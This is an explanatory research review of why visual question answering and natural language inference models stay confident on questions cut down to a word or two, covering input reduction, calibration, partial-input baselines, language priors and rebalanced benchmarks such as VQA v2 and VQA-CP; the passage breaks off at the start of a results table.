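# Language priors and dataset artefacts as explanations of confident answers to uninformative questions in VQA and NLI

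## What VQA and NLI benchmarks ask, and what a model's confidence means

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about an image. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. Researchers train and score models for both tasks on benchmarks, which are large collections of examples with answers supplied by people. Models that do well on these benchmarks often give confident answers even when most of the question, or the whole image, is missing.

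Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, give a simple case. A VQA model received a photograph with the question "What color is the flower?" and answered "yellow". Feng and colleagues then deleted the least important words from the question one by one for as long as the answer stayed the same, a test they call input reduction. Only "flower?" was left. The model still answered "yellow", and the probability it assigned to that answer went from 0.827 to 0.819. (A later comparison in the same paper lists 0.847 and 0.918 for this question, so by that count the model became more confident.)

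The photograph was unchanged, so "yellow" would be a reasonable answer to a question about the flower's colour, but "flower?" doesn't mention colour. A person might take it as asking whether the picture contains a flower, or what species it is, and would probably want to know which. The model could have reflected this ambiguity by spreading its probability over several answers. The way the benchmarks were created may partly explain why it did not.

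### How researchers built the benchmarks

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first version of the VQA dataset, which used 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes from an existing collection, MS COCO. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote three questions for each photograph. They had to "stump" an imaginary smart robot that could already recognise objects, scenes and facial expressions, using questions that any human could easily answer from the image. They also had to avoid questions that somebody could answer without looking at the image.

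Ten other workers then answered each question, usually in a single word. A model's answer earns full marks if at least three of the ten gave it, two-thirds if two did, and one-third if one did.

Because the answers are so short, most early VQA systems chose from a long, fixed list of answers. Agrawal and colleagues used the 1,000 most frequent answers, which cover 82.67% of the answers in their training data. The model in the flower example follows a design from *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (Kazemi and Elqursh, 2017), with a list of 3,000 answers that covers 92%. Such a model can only pick an answer from its list, so it cannot ask what a question means.

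*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which was built from photo captions. Each worker saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the examples in the instructions were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The original caption became the premise, and the three new captions became hypotheses labelled entailment, neutral and contradiction.

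SNLI ties both sentences in a pair to one photo, which settles an ambiguity in earlier datasets about whether two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if they do. SNLI holds 570,152 pairs, and about a tenth of them received labels from four more workers. For 98% of these pairs, at least three of the five labels, including the original author's, agreed.

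MultiNLI applies the same method to more varied text. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone conversations. Five of the genres appear only in the development and test data, so models can be tested on kinds of text that were not in the training data.

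Because every worker writes one hypothesis per label, the labels in both datasets are almost evenly balanced. A model that always guesses the most frequent label scores 34.3% on SNLI and about 36% on MultiNLI, so any accuracy well above that needs explaining. Because workers know the label before they write the sentence, any wording they habitually use for a label also enters the data. A pattern that predicts the label but is not part of the intended task is a dataset artefact, or an annotation artefact when annotators' habits cause it. The closest counterpart in VQA is a language prior, a tendency to give the answer that usually goes with a question's wording, whatever the image shows.

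Much of the later evidence also uses SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset of 107,785 crowdsourced questions on 536 Wikipedia articles (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). The answer to each question is a stretch of text that the model must find in the accompanying passage.

### From scores to confidence

A neural classifier first computes a score for every possible answer. These scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called the softmax then turns them into probabilities. For K answers with scores z₁ to z_K, the probability of answer k is

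p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose an NLI model gives contradiction a score of 2.0, neutral 1.0 and entailment 0.1. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The model answers "contradiction", and its confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer, is 0.66.

The probabilities sum to one whatever the input, so barring an exact tie, one answer gets the highest probability even for a blank image or a random string. With three labels, the confidence cannot fall below one third. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so if all three scores in the example drop by ten, to −8.0, −9.0 and −9.9, the probabilities do not change. A model's scores may therefore indicate very little support for any label while its confidence is still 0.66.

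A classifier always gives some answer to "flower?" the highest probability, but the softmax does not make that probability high. Scores close together give probabilities close together, so a model could in principle respond to every fragment with a nearly even spread. If it puts more than 0.8 on one answer, it learned to do so in training.

Confidence is also hard to interpret in VQA because several answers on the list may mean the same thing. Kazemi and Elqursh give an example in which their model, asked "What color is the ball?", assigns 0.33 to "red and white", 0.22 to "red", 0.19 to "white and red" and 0.17 to "white". The model splits its probability between two equivalent answers, the first and third, so the top figure understates its confidence that the ball is red and white. Their training objective encourages this splitting because it averages over all the answers that workers gave.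 If six of ten workers wrote "yellow" and four wrote "gold", the model does best in training by assigning 0.6 and 0.4, although either answer would earn full marks in the test.

Whether a given confidence is too high depends on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every p, the answers it gives with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. For example, 80 out of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

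Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a model gives 600 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 480 are right, and 400 at 0.6, of which 240 are right. Accuracy is 0.8 in the first bin, a gap of 0.1, and 0.6 in the second, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the answers, which here is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

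Calibration describes a whole population of inputs, so a model can be confident on little information and still be calibrated. If 80 of every 100 questions about the colour of a banana have the answer "yellow", a model that never sees the image and always says "yellow" with confidence 0.8 is perfectly calibrated on those questions, because it is right 80% of the time.

The other concerns reduced inputs, the short fragments that input reduction leaves. Input reduction keeps the model's answer fixed, so the model is exactly as accurate on the fragments as on the full questions when scored against the original answers. If its confidence also barely changes, its calibration error will barely change. The objection to a confident "yellow" must therefore be that "flower?" does not support any particular answer. Feng and colleagues make this objection when they call reduced inputs rubbish examples,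 meaning inputs that a person would not assign to any class but that a model classifies with high confidence. Their claim is based on what people can do with the fragments, and it does not settle whether a fragment carries information that people miss.

### Removing part of the input, in training or at test

Training on partial inputs examines a dataset, whereas masking or dropping words examines a model. The two tests are easily confused, and *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey by Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, groups both under "partial baselines".

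A partial-input baseline is a model trained and tested on only part of each example, such as the hypothesis alone or the question alone. In the procedure that Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber describe in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), researchers choose which part to keep, cut every training and test example down to it, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and test it on the reduced test set. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that inferring the relation between two sentences from only one of them is an ill-defined problem. Accuracy well above the most-frequent-label rate therefore means that the remaining part contains cues that predict the label.

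A full-input model, one trained on complete examples, does not necessarily reach its answers the same way. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained the same type of network on SNLI with the hypothesis alone and with both sentences, and measured accuracies of 0.70 and 0.91. The gap shows that the premise helps, but the full-input model could still be relying on the hypothesis alone in many of the cases it gets right. Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to a person learning a task from examples that permit cheating. A learner denied the relevant context has to cheat, whereas one given all the material may learn the task properly. On this view, a strong partial-input baseline is a reason to suspect that a full-input model cheats, but does not show that it does.

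A weak baseline is even less conclusive. In the 2019 paper, Feng and colleagues hid the label of each SNLI example in a pair of code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. Each code word occurred with all three labels, and only the pair identified the right one. Hypothesis-only and premise-only models learn nothing from the code words, while a full-input model can reach perfect accuracy without any inference.

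Input reduction and image removal test a model that has already been trained on full inputs, and they show how that particular model behaves. Image removal also measures the model's blind accuracy, which is its accuracy on image questions when no image is supplied. This has become a common check on current systems, and *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that some of them describe images they were never given.

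Removing parts of an input at test time gives a normally trained model a kind of input it was not trained on. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) found that such inputs are much less out-of-distribution for models trained with similar deletions. When a normally trained model answers a fragment confidently, the answer may reflect what the model relies on in complete questions, or only how it responds to unfamiliar input.

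The tests also tend to remove opposite parts of the example. A hypothesis-only baseline discards the premise, while input reduction on SNLI keeps the premise and removes words from the hypothesis. In VQA, the question-only baseline discards the image, while input reduction keeps it.

| Test | What is removed | When | What a positive result proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-input baseline | The premise or the image, in every example | Before training, and again at test | The remaining part predicts the label in this dataset, so a full-input model *could* exploit it |
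| Input reduction | The least important words of the question or hypothesis | At test only | This model keeps its answer without those words |
| Image removal | The whole image | At test only | This model answers without visual evidence; accuracy above chance means that it has another source of correct answers |

Removing images during training can have a very different effect from removing them at test. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) further trained copies of a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, on geometry problems by rewarding correct answers. Some copies trained with the diagrams and others without. When tested with diagrams, the original model solved 17.5% of the problems. Training with diagrams added 23.8 percentage points, and training without them added 13.7. When the researchers withheld the diagrams at test, the gains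 over the original model shrank to 3.6 and 4.4 points respectively. Most of the improvement therefore depended on having a diagram at test, even in copies trained without one. The model had already learned from images before this training, so the copies trained without diagrams are not strictly partial-input baselines.

A model's earlier training also makes its blind accuracy harder to interpret. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, correctly answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a knowledge-heavy image benchmark, with no image. But a text-only model that they trained on part of MMMU's questions did no better on the rest than before, so GPT-4o's blind success there seems to come mostly from general knowledge. Blind accuracy can also be low when a benchmark does contain patterns that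 a model could learn to use. On the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial reasoning, the text-only model began at 25.5%, about the level of guessing, and gained 13.6 points from training on the other questions.

There are three possible explanations for the confident answers. The dataset explanation is that skewed answer distributions and annotators' habits make benchmark answers predictable, and models learn to rely on these patterns. The overconfidence explanation, which Feng and colleagues favoured in 2018, is that neural networks assign high probabilities to unfamiliar inputs because they are not trained to be uncertain. The third is that the remaining fragments contain real predictive signal that people cannot see.

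## Input reduction: confident answers to questions cut down to a word or two

Feng and colleagues devised input reduction to check heatmaps, a popular way of explaining a text model's answer by colouring each word according to how much the answer depends on it. One way to measure this dependence is leave-one-out, which means deleting a word, running the model again, and seeing how far its confidence in the original answer falls. If such measurements are sound, repeatedly deleting the least important word should leave the words that matter most, and a person should be able to see why those words led to the answer, but Feng and colleagues ended up with fragments such as "did" and "dancing".

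### The algorithm

Let x be the input sentence, y the answer that the model gives to it, and f(y | x) the probability that the model assigns to that answer. The importance of the i-th word, x_i, is the confidence that the model loses without it:

g(x_i | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without x_i).

If deleting a word lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.60, the word's importance is 0.30. If the confidence rises, the importance is negative.

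Calculating exactly how much confidence the model loses when each word is deleted means running the model again for every word in the sentence, so Feng and colleagues used an approximation. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The gradient of the output with respect to the embedding gives the rate at which the confidence changes as each number changes. Multiplying each number by its rate and adding up the results gives the dot product of the embedding and the gradient, which estimates how much confidence the model would lose if the embedding shrank to zero. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the estimates for every word. The estimates could be poor because deleting a word is a large change and the gradient describes small ones, but Feng and colleagues report that the approximation selected the same words for removal as the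 exact calculation.

The basic procedure is then a loop:

1. Run the model on the full input and record its answer.
2. Estimate the importance of every remaining word.
3. Delete the least important word and run the model again.
4. If the answer is the same, go back to step 2. If it has changed, put the word back and stop.

The second step must be repeated after each deletion because the importance of the remaining words changes. One SQuAD question asks "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" The word "advertisement" is the most important after the first deletion but the least important after the second, so the procedure deletes it next. The question eventually shrinks to "What". Each deletion can therefore look reasonable on the heatmap at that step, even though together the deletions remove everything a person would need to answer the question.

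Step 4 requires only that the model's answer stay the same, which for SQuAD means picking exactly the same stretch of the passage. The answer doesn't have to be correct, and the model doesn't need a minimum level of confidence in it. An NLI model whose confidence in "contradiction" fell from 0.98 to 0.40 would pass, provided that neither of the other labels rose above 0.40. High confidence on the fragments is therefore an empirical finding rather than a consequence of the stopping rule.

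Input reduction favours fragments that keep the model confident, because at each step it removes the least important word, defined as the one whose deletion leaves the model most confident in its answer. An eleven-word question has about 2,000 possible fragments. Input reduction can show that the model stays confident on one of them, but not that it would be as confident on a typical fragment of the same length.

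Feng and colleagues wanted the shortest fragments they could find, but always deleting the least important word can lead to a dead end where any further deletion changes the answer. They therefore added a beam search, which follows several shortened versions of the sentence at once and may delete any of the k least important words. They set k to five because larger values gave comparable results. For a sentence of L words, the beam size is L − 3, with a maximum of five and a minimum of one, so an eight-word question has five candidates for deletion and a four-word question has one.

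### What the researchers cut and what they kept

Feng and colleagues applied the procedure to the validation sets of three benchmarks, using a well-known model of the time for each. They removed words from one part of each input and left the other part whole.

| Benchmark | Part cut | Part kept whole | Model | Accuracy on full inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Question | Passage | DrQA Document Reader | 77.4% |
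| SNLI | Hypothesis | Premise | Bilateral Multi-Perspective Matching (BiMPM) | 85.7% |
| VQA | Question | Photograph | Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer | 61.6% |

Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) point out in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* that deleting words from a reading comprehension passage would make the question impossible or trivial, because the answer is a piece of the passage. This is a practical reason to leave the passage intact.

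All three models process text with LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word and update a running summary. In the VQA model, as Kazemi and Elqursh designed it, the final summary of the question determines which regions of the photograph get the most weight, and it also goes into the classifier together with the features of those regions. A question cut down to "flower?" can therefore still direct the model to the flower. Feng and colleagues ran this model from a public reimplementation, *Strong baseline for visual question answering*, whose instructions call for the first version of the VQA dataset. The answers in that version are more skewed than those in the later, rebalanced one.

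### From a whole question to a fragment

The paper's fullest example is a SQuAD question about where the Broncos practised for the 2016 Super Bowl. According to the passage, the Panthers used the practice facility at San Jose State and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. DrQA correctly answers "Stanford University". It predicts the first and last words of its answer separately and chooses the span with the highest product of the two probabilities, so each step has two confidences. The last column gives their product.

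| Question at this step | Word deleted next | First word | Last word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | Broncos | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | the (first) | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | for | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | Bowl | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
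| Where did practice the Super? | the | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Where did practice Super? | Where | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| did practice Super? | | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The first word deleted is "Broncos". Without it, nothing in the question identifies one team, and a careful reader would have to divide their confidence between San Jose State and Stanford. The model's confidence in the first word of its answer rises by 0.02, and its confidence in the last word falls by 0.01. Leave-one-out ranks the team's name as the least important word in the question. Feng and colleagues point out that the method is not at fault, because a heatmap that left "Broncos" uncoloured would correctly show that the model neglects it. They attribute the neglect to overconfidence.

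They also describe the confidence as staying high throughout the reduction, which is true of the first six versions but not the last. When "Where" is removed, the product drops from 0.84 to 0.20, although the answer stays the same. The model's confidence therefore depends heavily on the word that indicates what kind of answer is needed, and hardly at all on the name that identifies the right one.

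In another SQuAD example, the passage says that the inventor Nikola Tesla received $100,000 from John Jacob Astor IV to develop a lighting system but spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model answers "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction cuts the question to "did", the confidence rises to 0.91.

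In the main SNLI example, the premise is "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". The model labels the pair a contradiction with a confidence of 0.977. When the hypothesis is reduced to "dancing", the model keeps that label, though its confidence falls to 0.706. This answer is odder than the one about Tesla, because "dancing" is in the premise and a person who had to choose a label would probably choose entailment.

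The paper's appendix has more examples, all of which the models answered correctly, but the reduced inputs vary a good deal in how much sense they make. "Are the giants playing" shrinks to "are", and the VQA model still answers "yes". "What color is the skiers backpack" becomes "color", with the answer "black". But "what is the man riding" becomes "man riding", and a person looking at a photograph of a man on an elephant could easily answer "elephant". In SNLI, the premise "trucks racing" entails "there are vehicles", and the model still predicts entailment when the hypothesis is reduced to "are", which is meaningless by itself. Another premise describes a man in a black shirt playing a guitar, and its hypothesis, "the man is wearing a blue shirt", shrinks to "blue", the word that makes the hypothesis false.

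### How short the fragments are, and how confident the models remain

On average, input reduction shortened SQuAD questions from 11.5 words to 2.27, SNLI hypotheses from 7.5 to 1.50, and VQA questions from 6.2 to 2.30. It removed about four-fifths of the words in SQuAD and SNLI and a little under two-thirds in VQA. In all three datasets, many inputs were reduced to a single word.

Feng and colleagues' plots show that the models' confidence has a similar distribution before and after reduction in every task. Confidence falls slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rises on VQA. The drop to 0.706 on "dancing" is therefore larger than usual, and the final drop in the Broncos example is larger still.

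Feng and colleagues report similar results for two tasks without paired inputs, sentiment analysis and a quiz game in which the model names the subject of a passage. They chose to present tasks with paired inputs because a one-word question is plainly too short for a person to answer.

These 2018 results are for LSTM models. Longpre and colleagues later found much the same behaviour in pretrained transformers, the larger networks that replaced LSTMs, when they reduced questions. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar also found it when they dropped the less important half of the words in NLI examples (*BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, 2021).

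Researchers have since used input reduction both to expose faults in models and to explain their decisions. Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019) included it in *AllenNLP Interpret*, a toolkit for explaining the predictions of language models. They class it as an adversarial attack, a way of exploiting a model's weaknesses, because the fragments are usually nonsensical and the predictions confident. Yet the fragment in their leading example makes sense. A model that labels names in a sentence needs only the words "in downtown" to mark the name of a place, and they present this as a rule the model has learned. Input reduction can therefore produce a fragment that explains a prediction or one that makes it seem absurd, and to decide which, researchers have to judge what the fragment means to people.

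### How people fared with the same fragments

Feng and colleagues tested that judgement in two studies with crowd workers. For each task, they sampled 200 examples that the model had answered correctly and reduced them, so the model's accuracy is 100% on both the original and reduced versions.

In the first study, one group of workers did the task with the original inputs and another with the reduced ones. Both groups also had the passage, premise or photograph, which the researchers left whole.

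In the second study, the researchers also shortened each example by deleting random words until it was the same length as the reduced version. Workers saw the original with both short versions and chose the short version they preferred. A preference rate near 50% means they found the reduced input no better than a random fragment.

| Task | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Preferred reduced to random |
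|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 53.7% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% | 42.3% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% | 49.9% |
| VQA | 76.1% | 40.6% | 61.6% |

(The SQuAD accuracies are F1 scores, which give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.)

Feng and colleagues conclude that people can no longer answer correctly and that the fragments look almost random to them. The results for SQuAD and for entailment in SNLI support this well. Accuracy falls by about 49 points in both, and for entailment it ends up below the one third expected from random guessing among three labels.

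The other two SNLI classes fit less well. Workers still labelled 60.6% of the reduced contradictions correctly, and on neutral examples they lost less than three points. Neutral accuracy hardly fell partly because it was low to begin with. Even with the full hypothesis, workers disagreed with the correct label almost half the time. Workers may also have been reluctant to say that a full sentence entails a stray word, which would make them right more often on contradictions and neutral examples even if they learned nothing from the word.

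The three SNLI figures together can be used to check whether habit alone explains the workers' accuracy. A worker who ignored the fragments and answered "neutral" half the time and each of the other labels a quarter of the time would score 50% on neutral examples and 25% on each of the others. Whatever the proportions, such a worker's three accuracies would add up to 100%, an average of 33%. The workers averaged 47% on the reduced hypotheses, which were only a word or two long, and 69% on the originals. So habit cannot account for all of their success, and they kept a little over a third of their advantage over guessing.

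VQA is also an exception in the second study, where workers preferred the reduced question to the random fragment 61.6% of the time. If each of the 200 examples received one vote and the workers had no real preference, the result would fall between about 43% and 57% in 95% of cases. Workers therefore seem to have seen some sense in the reduced VQA questions that the random fragments lacked. They also answered two in five of the reduced questions correctly.

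The preference study is also limited because workers said only which fragment they preferred, not what they could work out from either. A reduced contradiction can look no better than a random fragment and still allow a correct answer, as the 60.6% suggests, and a random fragment might too. The two studies therefore strongly support calling the fragments "uninformative" for SQuAD questions and entailed hypotheses, but only partly support it for contradictions and VQA questions. They hardly test the description for neutral hypotheses, because workers did little better with the full sentence.

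## The dataset explanation in VQA: answers learned from the question alone

Input reduction in VQA sometimes leaves fragments, such as "are" and "color", that contain no information about the picture but narrow down the answer. If "yes" is the usual answer to questions that begin with "are", a model that has learned this doesn't need the rest of the question. Researchers had been finding since 2015 that VQA models could do surprisingly well without the image.

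### Models that never saw the image

An early test used DAQUAR, a dataset of 12,468 questions and answers about photographs of indoor scenes. Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz (2015), in *Ask Your Neurons*, trained one network on the questions and photographs and another on the questions alone. The network with photographs answered 19.43% of the test questions correctly, and the question-only network answered 17.15%. People who guessed without the photographs managed 7.34%. (The text of the paper puts this figure at 7.86%, but in its results table that is the score of an earlier system.)

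The question-only network more than doubled people's score because it had trained on DAQUAR's own answers. Malinowski and colleagues describe what it learned as a form of common sense, for example that cabinets are usually brown, but people have common sense too. When asked "How many burner knobs are there?", the network answered "6" because the training data contained the same question, with that answer, about a different photograph. Part of the gap could come from wording, since a person who answers "couch" where the dataset has "sofa" gets no credit. But the network also led by 58.42 to 35.56 on a much more lenient score that credits related words.

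The photographs were useful despite the narrow gap between the two networks. People who saw them scored 50.20%, so the photographs contained plenty of information that a 2015 network could not extract.

Agrawal and colleagues found a similar pattern when they introduced the much larger VQA dataset. Their results, in per cent, divide the questions by the kind of answer they call for:

| | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
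|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| People, question only | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
| Model, question only | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| Model, question and image | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |
| People, question and image | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |

(The people and the models answered different portions of the test set.)

The question-only model scored almost ten points higher than the people who guessed. Adding the image helped it mainly on the "other" questions. On yes/no and number questions, which make up just over half of the dataset, the image added only about two points. For questions that begin with "are", one question-only model scored 73.96%, and a model with the image scored 73.58%.

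On yes/no questions, the question-only model scores 78.41%, less than eight points better than the 70.81% from always answering "yes". Blind guessing can therefore score well above 50%. Only 58.83% of the answers to these questions are "yes", but always answering "yes" scores higher than that because "yes" and "no" both earn full marks when the ten workers split, say, six to four.

### Why some answers are so common

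Agrawal and colleagues had asked their workers for questions that require the image, but even when each question does, the answers can be predictable across the dataset. You need the picture to be sure whether it contains a clock tower, but people looking at a picture rarely ask about one unless they can see it. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that the answer is "yes" to 98% of the VQA questions that start with "Is there a clock", and that answering "yes" to every question that starts with "Do you see a" gives an accuracy of 87%.

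The same habit can also favour "no". *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) studies the part of the VQA dataset that uses clipart scenes instead of photographs. In that part, 22 questions begin "Are there leaves on", and always answering "no" to them is 98.18% accurate. Workers saw many trees in full leaf but asked about leaves only when a tree was bare.

Other answers are common because of what the photographs show. Goyal and colleagues report that "tennis" is correct for 41% of questions starting with "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those starting with "How many". Zhang and colleagues found that "white" is correct for 23% of questions starting with "What color are the". Only some of these regularities hold outside the dataset. A model that answers "yellow" when asked the color of bananas will be right about most bananas anywhere. But answering "yes" whenever somebody asks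 if there is a clock works only if the person asking can see the picture, so a model that does this would be a poor guide for a blind user.

These shares are mostly tied to a question's opening words, so in input reduction they explain the answer "yes" to "are" well. They explain "yellow" in response to "flower?" less directly, because the reduced question no longer includes "What color is the". A language prior could account for that answer only if "flower" by itself is also associated with particular colours in the training data.

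### How training reaches "white" before the model can see the plate

Suppose the training data contain 100 questions about the colour of a plate. The answer is "white" for 70 of them, "blue" for 20 and "red" for 10, and the model can choose only among these three. Training adjusts the model to lower its average loss. The loss on one question is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so it is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks.

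An untrained model gives each colour a probability of about one third, so its average loss is ln 3, or 1.10. As long as it treats all plates alike, the rate at which the average loss changes as the score of answer k rises is

p_k − q_k,

where p_k is the probability that the model gives to the answer and q_k is the share of questions for which it is correct. For "white" this is 0.33 − 0.70 = −0.37, so raising the score of "white" lowers the loss. For "blue" it is +0.13 and for "red" +0.23, so lowering their scores helps. Training keeps moving the scores in these directions until the probabilities match the shares, at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The average loss is then 0.80, and the model has not yet used a single photograph.

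To reduce its loss further, the model has to use the image to tell white plates from the others. Doing this perfectly would bring the loss down to zero, which is a larger reduction than learning the shares gave. But it is harder to learn, because the network must find the plate and separate its colour from the tablecloth and the lighting. Until the network can tell the plates apart, the examples' effects on the score of "white" cancel out, because each of the 70 white plates pushes it up by 0.3 and each of the 30 others pushes it down by 0.7, a total of 21 in each direction. During this time, the model answers "white" for every plate with a confidence of 0.7.

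With a stronger skew, a model has even less to gain from the image. For "Is there a clock", 98 of every 100 answers are "yes". An untrained model that chooses between "yes" and "no" has a loss of 0.69. Learning the proportions of the two answers lowers the loss to 0.10 and gives the model a confidence of 0.98 in "yes". Using the image can reduce the loss by only the remaining 0.10.

Experiments on tasks without language support the general mechanism behind this account, but do not test its role in VQA. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) tested networks that receive two inputs at once, on tasks such as recognising digits, three-dimensional objects and hand gestures. Many came to rely on one input and ignore the other, which the paper attributes to differences in how fast they learn from each. *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026)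 cites a theoretical result that joint training can pass through a phase in which the network uses only one input, which can leave a lasting bias.

The VQA models discussed here all learned from their benchmark's own training questions, though *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias* (2025) describes a related imbalance in more recent models that combine images and text. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) looked for signs of the language prior in three models that were given the images, using 263 questions that each occur with at least 25 different images. The simplest model gave the same answer for at least half of the images on 56% of these questions. The other two models, which can focus on particular regions of an image, did so on 42% and 40%.

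A model that gives the same answer for different images can still be right. In the dataset, "What covers the ground?" appears only with pictures of snow, so "snow" is always correct. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh call such behaviour "correct" in a sense, because the training objective is meant to capture the dataset's statistics.

Wrong answers are stronger evidence of a language prior, since a model that misreads images at random should make varied mistakes. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2019) found in *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* that when models miscounted, they often answered "2", "1" or "3", which are also the most frequent counts in the training data. One of these models was Kazemi and Elqursh's, the design used in the flower example.

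### Giving the same question two different answers

Pairing each question with two similar images that have different answers can weaken the prior. Zhang and colleagues did this for yes/no questions about clipart scenes, which are easy to edit. They asked workers to change a scene as little as possible so that the answer to its question flipped. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could move the sun into open sky. The question alone then gives no reason to prefer either answer.

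A question-only model trained on the original data fell from 78.90% on the original test set to 65.98% on the balanced one, where always answering "no" scores 63.85%. A model that also received the scenes fell from 79.20% to 68.08%.

Zhang and colleagues then counted a pair as correct only if the model answered correctly for both scenes. A question-only model scores zero because it must give both scenes the same answer. Two models that received the scenes but were trained on the original data scored 3.20% and 9.84%. Tossing a coin for each scene would get 25% of pairs right, so these models must usually have given both scenes the same answer, much as a question-only model would. After training on balanced data, they scored 23.13% and 34.73%.

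Workers cannot edit photographs so easily, so Goyal and colleagues had them look for a second photograph instead:

1. A neural network found the 24 photographs most similar to the original.
2. A worker chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. "What is the woman doing?", for example, required a photograph with a woman in it.
3. Ten other workers answered the question for the new photograph.

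The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million question-image pairs, almost twice as many as the original. Goyal and colleagues balanced individual questions because balancing the answers across the whole dataset would not be enough. A dataset could have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers even if the answer to "Is there a clock" were almost always "yes".

They tested a question-only model and three models that also used images. The table below gives their accuracies in per cent, with the last column showing results after training on a balanced set about the same size as the original.

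| Model | Trained and tested on original data | Trained on original, tested on balanced | Trained and tested on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 41.47 |
| Basic model with image | 54.40 | 47.56 | 49.23 |
| Hierarchical Co-attention | 57.09 | 50.31 | 51.88 |
| Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling (MCB) | 60.36 | 54.22 | 56.08 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude from the falls in the second column that the models had learned to exploit language priors. They also mention another possible reason, which is that similar photographs are difficult to tell apart. That difficulty cannot explain why the question-only model lost 6.8 points, because it receives no images. The models with images lost between 6.1 and 6.8 points, so their lead over the question-only model hardly changed. If the photographs had been the main problem, that lead should have shrunk. The weaker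 prior therefore seems to explain most of the loss.

Retraining on balanced data made the models somewhat more responsive to the image. The co-attention model gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of pairs before retraining, and in 49.4% after training on the full balanced set.

### Changing the usual answers between training and test

VQA v2 weakens the prior but leaves it pointing the same way in training and at test, so a model can still profit from whatever skew remains. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, removed this advantage by rearranging the existing questions. They call the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors", and made it as follows:

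1. They merged the training and validation questions and grouped them by opening words and correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go into one group if the answer to both is "white". A question about a black dog goes into another.
2. They assigned whole groups to either the training set or the test set, so that no combination of opening words and answer appears in both.
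3. As they assigned groups to the test set, they chose training groups that contained as many of the same words as possible. In the version based on VQA v2, the training questions contain 99.01% of the content words in the test questions.

In that version, the most frequent answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set but "baseball" in the test set. Both sets take their photographs from the same collection, so a model that recognises what the photographs show should still do reasonably well.

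| Model | VQA v2 (%) | VQA-CP v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
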